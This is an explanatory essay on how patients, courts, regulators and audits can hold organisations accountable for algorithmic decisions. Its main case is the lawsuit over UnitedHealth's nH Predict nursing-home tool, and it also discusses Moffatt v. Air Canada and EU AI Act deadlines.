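Unless somebody can make an organisation respond, an auditor can publish a bad result without anything changing, as happened under New York's hiring law. Patients and their families have been trying to make UnitedHealth respond since November 2023 through a lawsuit over nH Predict, the tool it used to estimate how long people would need care after a hospital stay. The court record shows which questions the lawyers asked and which ones a judge made the company answer.

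### A prediction and a staff target

The patients had Medicare Advantage, a version of the American public insurance for older people that private insurers run with public money. According to Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at STAT, nH Predict compared a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of 6 million earlier patients, then estimated the length of stay and a discharge date.

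naviHealth's tool estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself. More than a year later, a federal judge called that decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth's case managers ran the tool, collected the medical records, and either pressed for more days or recommended refusal. A doctor then made the final decision. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the prediction in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Under the 1% target, ten patients with a predicted total of 100 days could stay for at most 101. If one patient needed five extra days, the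 other nine would have to leave a total of four days early.

Former case managers said they could lose their jobs for missing the target. UnitedHealth replied that the target was one of several performance measures, that it did not apply to individual patients, and that medical directors made the decisions under Medicare's criteria. Both accounts could be accurate, because a doctor can make every final decision and still rely on files and recommendations from staff who are under pressure to meet a target.

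### What the best-known figures measure

The case is best known for two figures. Patients won about nine in ten appeals, but only about one in 500 patients who were refused appealed. Cofone writes that the company knew both figures, but the court documents don't establish this.

The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) gives the first figure "upon information and belief", meaning that the patients believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. For the second, it cites a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies the allegations and says that the first figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. UnitedHealth could presumably calculate both rates for its own patients, but neither document gives them.

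*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has better evidence because it uses UnitedHealth's own data. The table shows how often the company's insurance arm initially refused requests to approve care in advance.

| Type of request | Refused in 2019 | Refused in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care in facilities after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
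| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Only the overall rate was public, so a regulator who followed it would have seen almost no change. The other two rows would have been enough to prompt questions.

However, they don't prove that nH Predict caused the increase. These refusals happened before patients entered a facility, whereas Walter's insurer cut short a stay that had already begun. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. The company was also testing other automation at the time, including a model that increased refusals. According to the minutes of one meeting, that increase came from evidence the original reviewers had missed. The subcommittee found the figures troubling regardless of whether software or people were responsible.

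### The documents a court asked for

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but kept two about the insurance contract. UnitedHealth's documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims. The judge wrote that the court would only have to investigate "whether UHC complied with its own written documents" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

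UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first round of evidence to the patients named in the lawsuit, but the court refused. In March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins issued the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which settled what the company had to hand over.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, what its makers wanted from it and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions, with the makers' names | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
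| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to manage this kind of care, and on expected savings | The group's total revenue and profits |
| Staff | Policies and training for nursing-home claims, and evaluations, pay and discipline for those who recommend care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
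| Refusals | Names and contact details of the staff involved in refusing 300 patients | The same details for the rest of the proposed class |

Most of this information concerns people, instructions and money. The order covers the period from 2017 because the patients want to compare the company's practices before and after it began using nH Predict, which UnitedHealth says happened in July 2019.

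The judge excluded the source code because it was not relevant to a claim about who made the decisions. If the patients had alleged that nH Predict discriminated by race, its data and rules might have mattered a great deal. Here, knowing how often medical directors departed from the predicted date would be more useful than the code. If they almost never did, the promise that doctors would decide would look doubtful, however the tool made its predictions.

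### Who benefits from opacity

Cofone's essay applies an argument from *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), an article by Cofone and Katherine Strandburg. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party relies on another who knows more and has different interests. For example, a car owner may not be able to tell whether a mechanic's expensive repair was necessary.

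Medicare pays private insurers a fixed amount per member, so each day a member spends in a nursing home costs the insurer money. If the insurer stops paying for a stay too early, it saves money and the patient is harmed. Secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to tell a justified refusal to pay from a harmful one.

Cofone adds that decision-makers choose convenient substitutes for what they are supposed to measure. Here the tool used the length of similar patients' stays as a substitute for a patient's need. The physician Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the health-care software that predicted cost, told Ross and Herman that length of stay also depends on family support and on what people can afford. If earlier patients went home because their money ran out, the tool would underestimate how long people like them need to stay, which would save the insurer money.

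The argument fits insurance better than lending, because Medicare and its members have delegated a task to the insurer.

It also gives a reason to be sceptical when companies defend secrecy. The worry about manipulation is reasonable for parts of nH Predict, because a nursing home earns more from longer stays and might exaggerate a patient's needs if it knew which answers added days. But knowing the refusal rate would not help anyone manipulate a prediction. To protect trade secrets, Cofone suggests giving the public overall results and error rates, and showing code or detailed tests only to auditors and regulators who must keep them confidential. A hospital employee told Ross and Herman that staff who asked about refusals were told "That's proprietary". Cofone would not accept that as a reason to withhold error rates.

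Cofone also wants organisations to ask, before buying a system, what it optimises and how often it fails. This should work when the buyer suffers from the errors, as a hospital might if a diagnostic tool missed tumours. An insurer that profits from wrongful refusals has less reason to ask, so someone else must be able to hold the insurer accountable.

### Records of the whole process

Anyone who investigates a refusal months later needs records of what happened. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a process reviewable if its records allow others to examine both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They take the idea from English administrative law, under which judges review how public bodies reach decisions. They propose examining the whole process in the same way at private companies, but not holding those companies to public-sector standards.

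An explanation of a prediction covers only one step of the process, which begins when an organisation commissions a system and continues through design, training and testing to individual decisions, their effects and any later investigation. For a nursing-home patient, the records could include the business case for buying the tool, its test results, the predicted discharge date, the medical notes the doctor opened, the doctor's reason for refusing and the result of any appeal.

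Burrell attributes opacity to secrecy, lack of training and complexity. Cobbe and colleagues add a fourth cause, which they call unwitting opacity. It occurs when the people who run a system don't think to record something that later turns out to matter. A court order can't recover this information because it was never recorded.

Partial records can also mislead an investigator. If an insurer kept the prediction and the doctor's signature but not the staff target, the doctor would appear to have acted alone. Too many records can bury the important ones, by accident or on purpose. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that UnitedHealth had produced over 60,000 pages and said it needed more time for some categories of data. A case about refusals across the country may need that many pages, but the patients' lawyers still have to find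 the few that matter. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance who is likely to review a system and what they will need. Recording everything would also threaten people's privacy.

### A standard the organisation cannot deny

Records show what happened, but a forum also needs a standard to judge it by. In the nH Predict case, UnitedHealth had written a sentence about who would decide claims, and the court could consider whether the company had followed it without settling how long anyone should stay in a nursing home. Because UnitedHealth wrote this standard itself, it can hardly object that the standard is unfair or unclear.

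But a company that writes its own standard can weaken it. It could state in the following year's documents that software may decide some claims, and new members would then have no such promise to enforce. The law can set a minimum that companies can't rewrite. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites a 2024 rule under which a Medicare Advantage insurer can refuse care after a hospital stay only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. An insurer that relied on a predicted date alone would break that rule, even if it had promised nothing about doctors in its contracts.

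### A person with a name and authority

According to the patients' complaint, Glennette Kell could not walk after emergency surgery on her leg. Each time UnitedHealth refused to pay for more care, she asked which doctor had made the decision, and the company allegedly would not tell her. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to name the doctors who made such decisions for 300 patients, the people who built nH Predict, and the members of the AI Review Board.

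A person named as responsible may still have had little power, like the operators Elish calls "moral crumple zones". Case managers who missed the target risked dismissal, and one told Ross and Herman about a caseload that had reached 40 patients in a week. Many of the studies that Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed call for human oversight without specifying who reviews a decision, what evidence they use, and what authority they have to overrule it. A deployer should have to name the executive who set the target as well as the employee who tried to meet it.

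Investigators can identify who is responsible without tracing exactly how software produced a result. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, point out that full traceability is also rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals, yet investigators can still hold people responsible for how they designed, used or supervised a product. This works best where the law already defines each person's duties. Pilots have published procedures to follow, but few such procedures exist for someone who sets a target around an algorithm.

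### Appeals that fix one case at a time

Kell did appeal. She entered a nursing home on 30 August 2023 with a referral for about three months of care, and two weeks later UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying. An outside reviewer restored her coverage on 27 September, but the company had sent a second refusal the day before, and it sent another in October. She lost her next appeals and paid about $10,000 herself.

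Appeals reviewers can restore one patient's benefits, but the complaint says they can't order an insurer to change how it uses a tool. They also see only the refusals that patients appeal. If the complaint's figures were right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,982 refusals would stand. If one in ten patients appealed instead, 9,000 refusals would still go unreviewed.

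According to the Senate report, a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct wrongful refusals before issuing them, or to approve care for patients likely to appeal and refuse it to everyone else. Either use would lower its reversal rate.

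Complaints can still reveal faults that no single appeal will correct. Killoran and Park propose sorting the reasons people blame an AI system into three groups. A complaint that the system is hard to understand suggests a lack of transparency, a complaint that it overruled someone suggests a lack of human control, and a complaint that its result is unacceptable suggests a breach of shared values. Killoran and Park draw these groups from earlier research but report no test of whether the groups help investigators find the right fault. Complaints can also be mistaken, so they are better treated as a reason to check the records than as proof of a fault.

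### A forum with power to compel

Ross and Herman depended on leaked documents and former employees. The Senate subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages from three insurers, including refusal rates that were not public. But it could only recommend changes, such as having the Medicare agency collect refusal rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jump.

A court can both compel evidence and award damages, but it is slow. In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, almost 28 months passed between the first complaint and the March 2026 order. According to the patients' lawyers in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), both sides still had to submit expert reports in August 2026, and the court had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead on behalf of all affected members. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t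 New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, calls the case one of the most important health insurance fights in the country. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first named plaintiff, died four months before the case began. His family had paid at least $12,000 a month for his nursing home for about a year.

Documents produced for a lawsuit go to the other side's lawyers, and the public may never see most of them. If the parties settle, UnitedHealth could pay without any court deciding whether it kept its promise.

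### Liability without an explanation

A forum can sometimes impose a consequence without learning how the software works. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that people travelling after a death in the family could buy a ticket and claim a reduced fare later. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes.

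In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

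The airline lost even though it had given the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal only had to compare the chatbot's answer with the written policy and decide whether a customer could reasonably rely on that answer. But a payment of this size gives an airline no reason to check its chatbot's other answers. The case was also easy because the correct answer was in writing, whereas no document states how many days of care Kell needed.

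The patients suing UnitedHealth argue that members overpaid because they bought a plan in which doctors would decide claims. If a plan is worth $100 a month when doctors decide and $95 when software does, every member has lost $5 a month, including those who never needed care. A court can assess that loss without determining whether a particular refusal was medically wrong.

In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients' lawyers say the request came too late. They also cite an earlier case in which the doctrine did not protect a practice that an insurer had not disclosed to the regulator. If the court applied the same reasoning here, a company that kept a practice secret from the regulator could lose this defence.

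To deter a company that cares only about profit, a penalty has to satisfy

chance of having to pay × penalty > gain from the practice

If a practice earns $300 million and the company has a one-in-four chance of being penalised, the penalty must exceed $1.2 billion to make the practice unprofitable on average. Ross and Herman estimated that UnitedHealth saved several hundred million dollars a year by limiting nursing-home stays, although some of those stays may have been unnecessary. Better records and stronger powers to demand them raise the chance that a company will have to pay, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

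### Which duties bind in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require several of these elements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Developers must build these systems to log events automatically and to allow people to oversee them. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

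Most of these duties don't apply yet, because the Omnibus amendment postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A developer could release a lending model in November 2027 and avoid the rules as long as it made no substantial changes. That might discourage the developer from fixing a serious fault, if the fix counted as a substantial change.

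The amendment also gave the European Commission's AI Office the power to demand information from companies and inspect them in person. The Office alone supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as with many chatbots, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

| Source of the duty | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
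| EU privacy law | An explanation of certain automated decisions | Binding |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Refusals of care must follow traditional Medicare's criteria | Binding |
| New York City's hiring law | A yearly bias audit of certain tools | Binding, but poorly enforced |
| An insurer's contract | Whatever it promises members, such as decisions by doctors | Binding until the insurer changes the terms |
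| AI Act rules for credit and hiring | Logs and human oversight | Binding from December 2027 |
| AI Act rules for AI in regulated products | Logs and human oversight | Binding from August 2028 |
| The Senate subcommittee's proposals | Refusal rates for each type of care, and audits when they jump | Recommendations only |
| A company's own AI policy | Whatever the company chooses | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

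A voluntary policy can still help a forum hold a company to account. If the company's rules require its review board to approve a tool, and the minutes show the board never discussed it, a court can ask why. But the company can abolish the board without breaking any law, and a patient who has already gone home may never learn that the board existed.
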